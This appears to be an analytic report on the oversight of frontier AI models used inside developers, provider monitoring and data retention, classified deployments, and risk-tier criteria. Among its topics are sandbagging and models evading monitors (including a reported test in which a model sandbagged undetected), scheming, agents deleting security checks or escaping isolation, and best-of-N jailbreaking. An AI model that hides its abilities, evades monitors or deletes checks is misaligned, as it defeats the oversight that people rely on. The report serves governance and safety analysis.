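Developers commonly keep a "helpful-only" version of a model for testing dangerous capabilities. This version lacks the training that makes the public version refuse harmful requests. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial that measured how much it helped people write virology protocols, compared with an older model or no AI. The company also used such versions to test how well the model could evade safeguards and run influence operations.

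In a test like this, the model may be the most capable one the company has, nobody yet knows its limits, and the testers have asked it to attempt something harmful. Because the model is deliberately set up not to refuse, only isolation and monitoring are left to prevent an accident, and the escape of OpenAI's agents in July showed that isolation can fail.

Commercial pressure may also loosen safeguards in everyday internal work. Stix and colleagues note that safeguards often make a model less capable, and that a company has less reason to perfect them when no customer will see the result. They infer this from incentives and have no measurements of internal safeguards.

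### Laws designed around a product launch

Kwon and Casper compared frontier AI laws and proposals from 2025 in the European Union, California, New York and the US Congress. They found that the rules followed the model of product regulation, in which a company develops a product and comes under scrutiny when it launches it. This model fits internal use badly, and they describe three gaps that result.

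It can be unclear which systems the rules cover. A system that speeds up a company's research is doing real work, but the company can describe it as part of research and development, which some rules exempt. The rules also assume that a product stays much the same. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it on the company's code and connecting it to new tools. By March it may be a very different system, although no single change looked important enough to report.

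The last gap is in information. When a company sells a model, regulators can learn about it from users, journalists, independent researchers and competitors, but they have none of these sources for a model used only inside the company. Under some of the rules, a regulator can demand detailed records only from a company it already knows to be covered, and it may need those records to find out whether the company is covered. By contrast, US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before they test a drug on people.

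Some laws already cover internal use. California and New York both require large developers to assess its risks and send regulators a confidential summary every quarter. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that "deploy" can often be read to include use inside a company. The better-supported criticism is that regulators can't check these summaries and that the more detailed duties usually begin at release.

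### Why companies say little

An international panel of AI experts wrote in 2025 that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". Competition is part of the reason. Charnock and colleagues point out that if a company reports how it divides its computing power, it may reveal its research strategy or a major training run months before release. Competitors who see a sharp shift towards internal research may speed up their own. A company that admits its agents work for hours without human review also invites criticism that competitors can avoid by staying silent.

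Competitive pressure affects security as well as disclosure. Kwon and Casper write that securing a highly capable internal model would require computers cut off from the internet, tight limits on who may use the model, special hardware to guard the weights, and monitoring of staff. These measures cost money and slow the work, while a company that develops such a model first can use that advantage to extend its lead. Disclosure rules could also backfire, because a developer that must publish whatever it finds has a reason to investigate less thoroughly.

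### How much was really unmonitored?

Adler (2025), who writes the newsletter Clear-Eyed AI, reviewed public materials for *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*. He concluded that companies used powerful unreleased models to write security code and analyse safety tests, and that much of this use went unmonitored. He argued that outsiders should assume a company can't see all the ways its staff use its models unless it specifically says otherwise.

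This is a sensible rule for deciding who has to provide the evidence, but a poor way to find out what companies do, because a company that monitors its agents may keep quiet about it for fear of helping someone evade the monitors. Stix and colleagues more cautiously said there was no public evidence either way on how closely companies scrutinised their internal systems.

Charnock and colleagues cite more recent evidence, including OpenAI's account of how it monitors its internal coding agents and Anthropic's commitment to keep central logs that reveal worrying behaviour and security threats. They also describe a three-week exercise in which David Rein of METR attacked some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. So by early 2026 at least two leading developers had some internal monitoring, which undercuts the claim that internal use is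 simply unmonitored. But internal use may still get less oversight than its danger warrants and less than safer deployments get, which is all the weak version of the critics' claim requires.

### A minimum for all internal use

Adler proposed that, at minimum, a company should log every internal use of its frontier models, which it could do without first working out which uses are dangerous. It would then analyse the logs for signs of misbehaviour such as scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, and follow up on anything suspicious. He thought that as models become more capable, companies would probably also need controls on all internal use, able to intervene in the most urgent cases as they happen.

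Suppose an agent tidying up the code that controls access to a model's weights deletes a check. With a log, the company can later find out which agent made the change and what instructions it had. Analysis makes it likely that somebody notices the deletion, perhaps because an automatic reviewer flags every deletion in security code. In follow-up, an engineer restores the check, reviews the agent's other changes and works out whether the deletion was a mistake. These steps may take days, and although the code can still be repaired then, any weights copied in the meantime can't be recovered. A real-time control would block the deletion until a person approved it.

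This kind of monitoring starts only once a model is in use. METR therefore wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and to forecast them before training to avoid building models they could not handle safely. Stix and colleagues proposed testing for scheming before internal use and giving staff tiered access based on need and possibly security clearance. They also proposed a board to oversee decisions about internal deployment, a team to enforce those decisions, and emergency plans agreed with governments. Anthropic took a step in this direction by testing Mythos Preview for 24 hours before giving it to staff widely. A day is enough to catch obvious problems, but a dangerous model could still pass by behaving well during the tests.

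### What developers could report to outsiders

Regulators can't use logs that stay inside a company, so several of these proposals also call for disclosure. Delaney and colleagues propose that a developer write a risk report whenever it begins to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would contain a safety case that deals separately with a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses it. For each, the developer would present evidence about means (whether the model or employee could do serious harm), motive (whether they are inclined to) and opportunity (whether the controls would let them). The developer would also have to set out the best arguments against its own conclusion.

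The developer would update the report within 14 days if new facts undermined the safety case, and every three months in any event. Details of how it guards against its own employees would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because a dishonest employee could use them to evade the safeguards.

Under this proposal, a developer has to show only that internal use adds little to the risk from AI systems and other tools that are already public. The standard is practical, but it weakens as public models become more dangerous. If a competitor releases a model with strong hacking skills, an internal model with the same skills adds less risk, even though it may have far greater access to sensitive systems. A developer would have to count that access as part of the added risk, which is the intent of the guide.

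Charnock and colleagues offer a longer list of questions about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They single out four that they think would tell outsiders a lot at little cost to the company:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- How do the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
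- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and by what method?

Under the proposal, companies would answer every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. They would publish a summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted assessors. They would also report new uses on privileged tasks, even when an earlier safety case covers the risk, so that important uses don't go unrecorded.

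### The replies

Defenders of lighter internal oversight can point out that companies know their employees. A public service has millions of users it has never met, while a developer interviews its staff, may check their backgrounds and can dismiss or sue them. This is a good reason to expect less misuse per person. But foreign agents are hard to detect, and Anthropic said in February 2026 that defending against sophisticated insiders required more security than it had yet achieved. Vetting also does nothing about misalignment, because an agent can delete a security check even if the engineer who started it is honest.

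Another reply is that internal use is small and contained, but a small share of requests can still account for most of the expected harm. Suppose internal use makes up 2% of a company's requests, and the average internal request carries 100 times the expected harm of a customer's. Internal use then accounts for about two-thirds of the total expected harm. The factor of 100 is invented, but at a 2% share, any factor above 49 gives internal use more than half of the total.

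The argument from containment is stronger. Delaney and colleagues accept that a model in internal use would probably be no easier for an outside hacker to steal than one already serving the public, and perhaps harder. But containment protects outsiders only while it holds. Adler notes that a car company can test a prototype on its own grounds without endangering pedestrians, but he thinks an AI company is more like a laboratory that handles new pathogens, because a leak there can reach everyone. An AI company's model may also be writing the code that is supposed to contain it.

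Researchers may also object that monitoring slows them down and exposes secrets. Logging and later analysis need not delay anyone's work, but a control that makes an agent wait for approval will delay it whenever it raises a false alarm. Complete logs would contain the company's research ideas, so a thief could find them in one place. The company can reduce that risk by limiting who may read the logs and how long it keeps them.

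Disclosure to outsiders raises harder questions about security and cost. METR concedes that transparency sometimes reduces security, and that secrecy about a model gives it some protection. A detailed description of a company's monitors could help an attacker, or a misaligned model that reads it, evade them. Kwon and Casper also take seriously the risk that trade secrets given to a regulator might leak, though they note that regulators in banking, nuclear power and medicine have found ways to check confidential information. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting to fall at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models. They did not estimate that cost, so the claim that reporting would be cheap remains untested.

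### What evidence would decide the question

Most published arguments on both sides concern incentives, but measurements would be more useful, starting with how much more dangerous internal models are than public ones. Delaney and colleagues suggest controlled trials that compare how much internal and public models help people with dangerous tasks, and "honeypot" tests, which give a model an apparently unwatched chance to misbehave. If internal models added little capability and had narrow permissions, the critics' case would be much weaker.

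A company would next need to measure how much of its internal activity it monitors, and how well, with separate figures for ordinary coding agents, agents with access to training systems or weights, and helpful-only models under test. It could then compare these figures with those for its public service. Useful measures include the share of AI-written code that enters important systems without human review, and the number of people who can use model versions with fewer safeguards.

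Depth of review is harder to measure, but companies can test it. They can plant bad behaviour and measure how much of it the monitors catch and how many false alarms they raise. They can also train a model to attempt sabotage and see whether the controls stop it. If internal monitors caught at least as much as the monitors on the public service, over a similar or greater share of activity, that would be strong evidence against the critics. A much lower detection rate for the most privileged agents would support the critics.

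Someone outside the company would have to check the results, since a developer can describe its own systems too favorably. Charnock and colleagues point to a first attempt in May 2026, when METR published a risk report after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models.

How an incident came to light is a better guide to the quality of oversight than the number of incidents, because a company that watches closely will find more of them than one that doesn't. Several incidents from 2026 can be examined this way. If the company's own monitors detected the incident within minutes, oversight was working at least in part. A company that learned of it from the victim, or weeks later while searching old records, was not giving that deployment the attention its danger required.

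## The case for limits on monitoring: customer confidentiality and state secrecy

The logs that critics want developers to keep can contain a customer's secrets as well as evidence of a model's misbehaviour. Banks, hospitals and law firms argue that a provider that stores and reads their prompts to detect misbehaviour puts confidential information at risk. Governments have a further objection, because only people with security clearance may see classified records.

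Suppose three banks use the same model to prepare unannounced mergers, and their prompts name the companies and the prices. If the provider keeps prompts for 30 days, a hacker or corrupt employee who gains access to its storage can trade on a month of secret deals from all three banks. A break-in reveals very little if the provider discards the prompts immediately.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists more practical objections. A firm that lets another company hold its data has to notify its clients, update its contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Many firms must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Reviewers at an AI company lack the training and clearance that these firms' own staff have to read such records.

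Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that these customers objected to who would do the reviewing rather than to monitoring itself. Companies have long watched their own employees for insider threats, and many wanted help doing the same for agents. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, spent months working out terms with Anthropic. They wanted to settle who would hold the data and the encryption keys, what data automated review could access, and when, if ever, a person could look at it.

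It is less clear how often the law forbids a provider to keep the data. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* says that storing proprietary data violates the European Union's data protection law, but that law lets companies contract outside firms to store and process data. In the United States, OpenAI lets healthcare customers with a signed health-data agreement process patient records on some services even when it retains the data. For many firms, then, whether to accept retention depends on cost, contracts and trust. The rules on who may read a record are harder to satisfy, because better security at the provider doesn't authorise its staff to read it.

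### Why providers want a record

Providers answer that a system that checks each request alone and then deletes it will miss the most serious attacks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts and each one succeeds or fails independently, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. A monitor with a record of earlier attempts could detect the repetition and flag the account after a few dozen.

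Some attacks contain no suspicious request. Someone using an employee's stolen credentials may send requests that each look normal, and only a change in the account's usual behaviour reveals the theft. Anthropic says it has seen misuse of this kind. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* describes another case from Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, an operation against about 50 organisations. One AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

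These examples are strong evidence for keeping some record, but don't show how long to keep it. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic argues for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing that this has to be 30 days. Any fixed period leaves a gap. If the provider deletes everything after 30 days, it never holds two requests at once from an attacker who makes one every six weeks.

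The examples also don't show that the provider must keep the record. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese news article, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research says that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something. But the customer could store that record on its own computers, where the provider's software could search it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic adopted this idea after a dispute that lasted most of the summer.

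### The dispute over the 30-day rule

Anthropic's rule took effect on 9 June 2026, when it designated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines the term as models whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if someone misuses them. Under the rule, Anthropic keeps all prompts and outputs from these models for at least 30 days, on every platform that offers them, including other companies' clouds. Anthropic has since designated two more pairs of models, the latest on 9 November.

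The change did not affect consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. It did affect organisations with ZDR, though they could keep using older models on the old terms. They could also turn on retention for a single workspace, a subdivision of their account, and keep ZDR everywhere else. A law firm could try Fable on its public marketing material without exposing its client files, but it could not use Fable on those files without letting Anthropic retain them.

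Anthropic also restricted its own staff, who by default can't read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log that they can't alter records each access. These are serious protections against casual snooping, but they don't help a bank whose rules allow only its own cleared employees to look. Anthropic may also keep flagged conversations, the ones its reviewers are most likely to read, for longer than 30 days.

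Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes an Anthropic report that predicted the policy would be unpopular with customers and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

On 19 August, OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing, a zero-retention safety system. It noted that some recent deployments had required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content, which conflicted with many organisations' obligations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) made the comparison with Anthropic explicit. It also reported that OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that detecting risks requires some context over time.

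On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a system in which the customer stores the records. Anthropic said it had designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security cautions that these were large buyers who chose to take part, so their views can't be taken as representative of the market. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tested the system privately before Anthropic opened a public beta on 23 November.

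According to Metz's account of the beta, customers must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days but may now do so in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic gave up custody of the records but still searches them. Some coverage described these changes less exactly, as the end of Anthropic's retention requirement.

OpenAI had promised to start its own rollout in September and to publish a technical white paper. It had evidently published the paper by late November, when its documentation listed ZDR with Private Safety Processing as an option and referred customers to an appendix of the paper.

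Anthropic promised an alternative twelve weeks after its rule took effect. Competition made the strict rule hard to sustain, as Anthropic had feared, but it also pushed both companies towards designs that may preserve much of the monitoring. A customer that would have stayed on an older model with no cross-session monitoring may now accept such monitoring.

### Following a record through each system

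Suppose a thief steals an API key from an employee of a drug company and uses it over two weeks to ask 40 questions about breaking into a hospital network, none of them alarming alone. Under ZDR with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's existing filters check each request as it arrives, and the text stays in storage that the drug company set up and controls. Automated systems examine related requests together and detect the pattern. The drug company receives an alert, and OpenAI's staff use the alert's category and severity to decide whether to take action, such as restricting the account. The drug company's security team can check its own records, find that the employee was on holiday, and cancel the key.

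With EFS, the prompts and answers move to the drug company's own cloud account, and Anthropic or its cloud partner promptly deletes its temporary copies. Monitoring software searches the stored text for signs of attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended. Metz reports that it runs in occasional 15-minute scans. When the software finds something, it produces an alert report that Anthropic calls a "Safety Case", which is unrelated to the structured safety arguments of the same name. Abdullahi says the report gives the category of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts, but none of their text. The drug company's team uses the numbers to find the transcripts, reads them and tells Anthropic what it concluded.

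The table compares these arrangements with Anthropic's original rule, which still applies to customers who don't have an alternative.

| | Anthropic's standard rule for Covered Models | OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS with all options on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the content is** | With Anthropic or the cloud company that supplies the model | On infrastructure the customer controls | In the customer's own cloud account |
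| **Who holds the keys** | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| **What the automated monitor reads** | Stored prompts and outputs | Related prompts and responses | Prompts and responses over a rolling period |
| **What the developer's staff can see** | Flagged content, through approved reviewers | The category and severity of an alert | Information about the alert, without prompts or responses |
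| **Who investigates** | Anthropic | The customer, though OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer, which reports back to Anthropic |

The last column assumes that the customer has turned on every protection. In September Anthropic said that storage in the customer's account, customer-held keys and fully automated review were separate choices, so a company could use EFS with only some of them. When a customer reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, Amazon or Google operates the safeguards, and the data stay inside that company's environment.

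Anthropic's role also looks larger in the beta than in the first announcement, which said that alerts would go directly to customers. Metz reported in November that Anthropic receives an alert too, but has no access to the related data. This improves safety because a customer can no longer ignore a warning without Anthropic knowing there was one.

OpenAI has not ruled out keeping customers' content either. It can withdraw ZDR to investigate severe risks. It can also move a customer to a mode called Private Retention for particular models, which stores the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure OpenAI manages. Staff may not read these logs unless the law requires it. The documentation does not limit this mode to suspected severe misuse, so OpenAI's promise of ZDR is less absolute than the August contrast with Anthropic suggested.

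### What customers have to trust

Even when a customer holds its own encryption keys, the monitor has to read the customer's text unencrypted at some point, because software can't ordinarily search encrypted text for signs of a cyberattack. Private Safety Processing and EFS come with a promise that no employee of the developer will see the content, but the promise doesn't cover the developer's programs. The customer has to trust that the program reading its text looks only for serious misuse and sends out only the agreed signal.

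Gogia says that this kind of monitoring is entirely feasible, since security teams have worked from indirect signals for a generation, and that the difficulty is verifying it. In Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure discusses possible solutions. One is confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot inspect. Another is remote attestation, in which the processor produces a cryptographic proof of which program it is running. A bank could check this proof and withhold its keys if anyone had altered the monitor.

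Software updates make this harder. A provider wants to change its monitor as soon as it learns of a new attack, perhaps several times a week, and after each change the proof no longer matches the program that the bank approved. The bank can inspect every version, which delays its protection against new attacks, or accept new versions automatically, which means trusting the provider again. Tetali lists updates among the open problems, along with appeals, incidents and whom each party has to trust.

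According to Metz, OpenAI has also begun early trials of private inference, a stronger form of privacy that would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its models process them. If that works, the safety checks will have to run inside the same protected environment as the models, and OpenAI will depend still more on automatic signals that its staff cannot compare with the text.

These protections have exceptions and do not reach everyone. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps flagged images for human review even under ZDR. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* says that Private Safety Processing excludes the consumer versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic checks whether an organisation is eligible for EFS, and its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that applying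 does not guarantee access. A solo lawyer owes her clients the same confidentiality as a large firm, but if she can get neither arrangement, she must choose between an older model and a provider that keeps her prompts.

### Covered Models without cross-session monitoring

When Anthropic announced EFS in September, the system wasn't ready, so the company let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR in the meantime. It later added Fable 5.2. Real-time filters still check requests, and Anthropic can still enforce its usage policy. But its monitors have no stored text to search, so they cannot find patterns across sessions. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it was "not sufficient".

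Anthropic has limited the exposure by offering the option only for Fable models, which have the full safeguards, and not for the Mythos versions. The option is also meant for customers' internal business applications, so Anthropic knows which organisation is responsible, and an established bank is less likely than an anonymous account to plan an attack. However, certain products built on Claude may extend the option to their own business customers, which puts another company between Anthropic and the user.

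Knowing the customer also offers little protection against stolen credentials, one of the main reasons Anthropic gave for monitoring over time. A thief who obtains a bank's key gets its ZDR status too. If he splits his work into harmless-looking requests, each one only has to pass the real-time filters, and Anthropic has no record of the text to search afterwards. The bank might notice if it keeps and examines its own logs, but the temporary arrangement lacks the EFS monitoring designed to help it do so.

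The gap lasted at least 12 weeks, from 1 September to the start of the beta, and it continues for any eligible customer that has not yet moved to EFS. Anthropic's policy describes the arrangement as temporary but gives no end date, and it does not disclose how many customers have the arrangement or what share of Fable's requests they send. The arrangement may matter little if it covers 1% of requests, from careful companies, but if it covers most business use of Fable, then Anthropic exempted much of the traffic that the strict tier for its most capable models was meant to cover. Anthropic can withdraw the option in response to misuse, but it is least likely to see the kind of misuse that led it to require retention.

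### When customers investigate themselves

Private Safety Processing and EFS both leave it to the customer to read flagged conversations. This has advantages, because an employer knows what its staff are supposed to be doing and may be able to suspend an employee, cancel her credentials and inspect her laptop. A provider can do little more than block the account.

The customer needs people to do this work. Help Net Security notes that a regulated firm using EFS now has to staff the alert queue itself. A large bank already has a security team on duty at night, but a smaller company may have only one specialist, who might not see a Saturday alert until Monday morning. Gogia similarly says that ZDR in general moves the burden of investigation without removing it.

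More seriously, the customer may not want to find misuse. Suppose the monitor flags a senior trader who has used an agent to break into a competitor's systems. The trader earns the bank a lot of money, and admitting the break-in would bring in the police and regulators. Or suppose the person misusing the model belongs to the security team that receives the alerts. In either case, the bank can report a false alarm, and Anthropic has no text to check the report against. Under Anthropic's standard rule, its approved reviewers could have opened the conversation.

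Developers can use the alerts they do receive as a partial check. If most banks dismiss 90% of their alerts and one dismisses all of them, that bank stands out. So does an account that keeps producing the same kind of alert after the customer has supposedly fixed the problem. But developers can't settle a particular case from the numbers alone, because a company whose staff legitimately test network defences will also produce many false alarms.

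OpenAI keeps more power in this situation because it can act on an alert's category and severity even if the customer disagrees. Honest customers bear the risk of false alarms. If the system wrongly flags a hospital's research on a dangerous virus as an attempt to build a weapon, OpenAI may restrict the account without having read any of the research. To win an appeal, the hospital might then have to hand over the confidential material it chose ZDR to protect.

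Limits on human review also make the monitors harder to improve. Under the standard rule, Anthropic's reviewers can see which alerts were mistakes and learn why. With EFS, Anthropic does not use customers' data to train its classifiers, so it depends on what customers choose to report. Customers have good reason to report false alarms, which waste their staff's time, but less reason to report attacks that the monitor missed, which they may never discover. Anthropic could reduce this problem by planting test cases in accounts whose owners agree, and measuring how many the software detects and how customers respond.

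### Classified networks

When a customer's material is a state secret, the provider can't simply ask for a copy when a warning appears. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the US Department of War (the Pentagon) use its models in classified systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company will not allow: mass surveillance inside the United States, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

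The agreement handles secrecy by placing some oversight inside the classified setting. The department uses the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safeguards and can update its classifiers. OpenAI engineers with security clearance work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says it has not supplied models without safety training and will not put its models on edge devices, meaning hardware in the field such as a drone. A developer may see no more of how a model is used on such a device than it would with an open-weight model.

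OpenAI also argues that the cloud-only rule makes fully autonomous weapons impossible because they would need a model on the device, but this claim is too strong. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) points out that cloud networks could run automated decision-making systems, although they are easier to control or cut off if something goes wrong. For example, a targeting system could send images to a remote model and receive instructions back. The rule allows OpenAI to monitor use and intervene, but it does not by itself determine what the military may ask the model to do.

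### What the contract forbids

The contract extracts OpenAI published are more conditional than the company's summary. The department may use the system for "all lawful purposes". The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, but this clause does not forbid such use where none of them requires it. The limit on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions for which the same authorities already require human approval.

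OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when the parties signed it, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The extracts only partly support this. They give a date, January 2023, for a Pentagon directive on testing autonomous systems, but the clause on human control refers to law and policy without a date. The full contract may settle the point.

On 2 March, OpenAI announced an amendment that strengthened the wording on surveillance. It bars intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, including with personal information bought from commercial sources. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for dispute about Americans whose messages turn up in a search aimed at foreigners.

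### Anthropic's refusal and the supply-chain designation

Anthropic had wanted explicit limits on the surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon offered terms that included some of Anthropic's language, according to a person familiar with the talks who spoke to Bloomberg. Anthropic thought the terms would still let the department set the restrictions aside when it considered this necessary. The two sides therefore disagreed about who could override the limits as well as what the limits said.

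Hours before OpenAI announced its deal, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*, reports that the government had never done this to an American company. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out its models over six months. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, went further, saying that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI publicly disagreed with the designation, and Anthropic said it would challenge it in court.

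Several lawyers doubted that the government's action would survive. Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, said the designation could apply only to work on the department's own contracts. Others said the law required a completed risk assessment, notice to Congress, an attempt at less intrusive measures and a real danger of sabotage by an adversary. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice said it was not at all clear how an adversary could exploit Anthropic's usage restrictions to sabotage military systems.

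Kahn and Bloomberg were writing on 28 February, before a court could rule. Hegseth's broadest version of the ban evidently did not take hold, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft were still offering Anthropic's models in November, and Metz reports that Anthropic had just completed the largest initial public offering in history. This does not show whether the narrower designation, which covered the Pentagon's own contracts, still applied by then.

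### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can read the published clauses and OpenAI's public commitments about cloud-only use and its own safeguards, but they cannot see the rest of the contract, the instructions given to the models or any records of their use. OpenAI says its setup will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. That check would be independent of the department, but OpenAI would be checking compliance with its own contract, and it wants to keep the department as a customer.

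The announcement also does not state how many cleared researchers OpenAI has, what share of classified requests they or the classifiers examine, or whether the researchers can stop a use at once. If a researcher found an analyst using the model to search purchased location data on Americans, she could report it to OpenAI colleagues with the right clearance and to officials at the department, but she could not show the evidence to a journalist, an outside auditor or most of her own company.

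OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. The designation of Anthropic suggests that a dispute with the Pentagon can do a company serious harm, even if the company has not accused the Pentagon of breaking a contract. Regulators can ask to see the logs of a bank that uses EFS, but the published extracts give nobody outside OpenAI and the Pentagon a comparable role in OpenAI's classified work.

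## How tiers are defined and what happens at their edges

Every scheme described so far requires someone to assign deployments to tiers. Nobody can measure the risk of a deployment directly, so developers and lawmakers sort by something easier to observe, such as a test score or a company's revenue. Deployments near a boundary can be placed in the wrong tier, and some developers and users have reason to put them there. The table compares six common criteria. Most schemes combine two or three.

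| Criterion | What it tracks | Who measures it | How it misclassifies | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured capability** | What the model can do in tests | Usually the developer, sometimes with outside testers | Tests miss skills that better tools would bring out | Test half-heartedly |
| **Training compute** | The effort spent on building the model | The developer | Efficient models can be dangerous below the line | Stop training just short of the line |
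| **Developer revenue** | Ability to pay for compliance | The company's accountants | Misses a rich laboratory that sells nothing | Delay sales until the next year |
| **Purpose** | The harm a particular use could do | The developer or customer, by declaring it | One general agent does many different jobs | Declare a harmless purpose |
| **User identity** | How likely the user is to cause harm | The provider, through documents and account checks | Some dishonest people pass, and some honest ones fail | Steal an approved account |
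| **Setting** | What the model can reach and whom it can affect | The developer | A sealed test environment may have a way out | Describe practical work as research |

Measured capability is the basis for tiers that comes closest to what people fear, but the result depends on how hard the testers try. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's capability levels, treats any one round of tests as a lower bound, because better tools and prompts may later bring out more skill. OpenAI therefore tests versions that rarely refuse, at their highest settings. A model may also hide its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors in adversarial tests. These tests don't show that Astra would sandbag unprompted, but they make a low score weaker evidence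 than a high one.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The developer knows it and can estimate it before training begins, but it is becoming a worse guide to how dangerous a model is. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, and a rule that counts only the small model's own training will leave out most of the compute behind its capabilities.

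A company's revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous its models are. Lawmakers use revenue thresholds to spare small companies the cost of compliance, but a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors can build a powerful model before it sells anything, as Safe Superintelligence plans to do.

Purpose and setting can both change while an agent is working. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, or from internal to external deployment. Suppose a research agent is repairing test code in a sealed environment, and an engineer gives it permission to edit the company's main code. The agent is now in internal deployment, although the model is the same, and the review will happen only if someone notices the change. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with contributors from Chinese and Western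 institutions, accounts for this problem in its definition of frontier AI, whose boundary moves with a system's tools, permissions and operating environment.

Identity checks have the weaknesses described earlier for Daybreak, and a provider can quickly change which users qualify. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported on release day that OpenAI planned to expand access from select customers to all approved Daybreak Red customers within weeks. At the end of November, OpenAI still listed a separate approval.

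### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's framework sets capability levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

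In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to equipment and complete the whole process without a person. Because the baseline is fixed at 2021, the test does not weaken as competitors release stronger models, unlike the standard that Delaney and colleagues propose for internal use.

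A High rating has different consequences in each area:

- **Biology and chemistry.** OpenAI must secure the model against theft, and must have strong safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it.
- **Cybersecurity.** The same rules apply, and OpenAI must also have strong safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. The framework gives no number for "large-scale".
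- **Self-improvement.** OpenAI must secure the model against theft.

A model is rated High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The short list of requirements for this rating is surprising because the skill matters most inside the company, yet the rating alone does not require safeguards on internal use. OpenAI may ask for a separate report on misalignment if the model can also carry out long tasks without direction.

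A Critical rating takes effect earlier, requiring OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards while it is still developing the model, whether or not it plans a release. The framework also requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version contains no such standard. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it built one.

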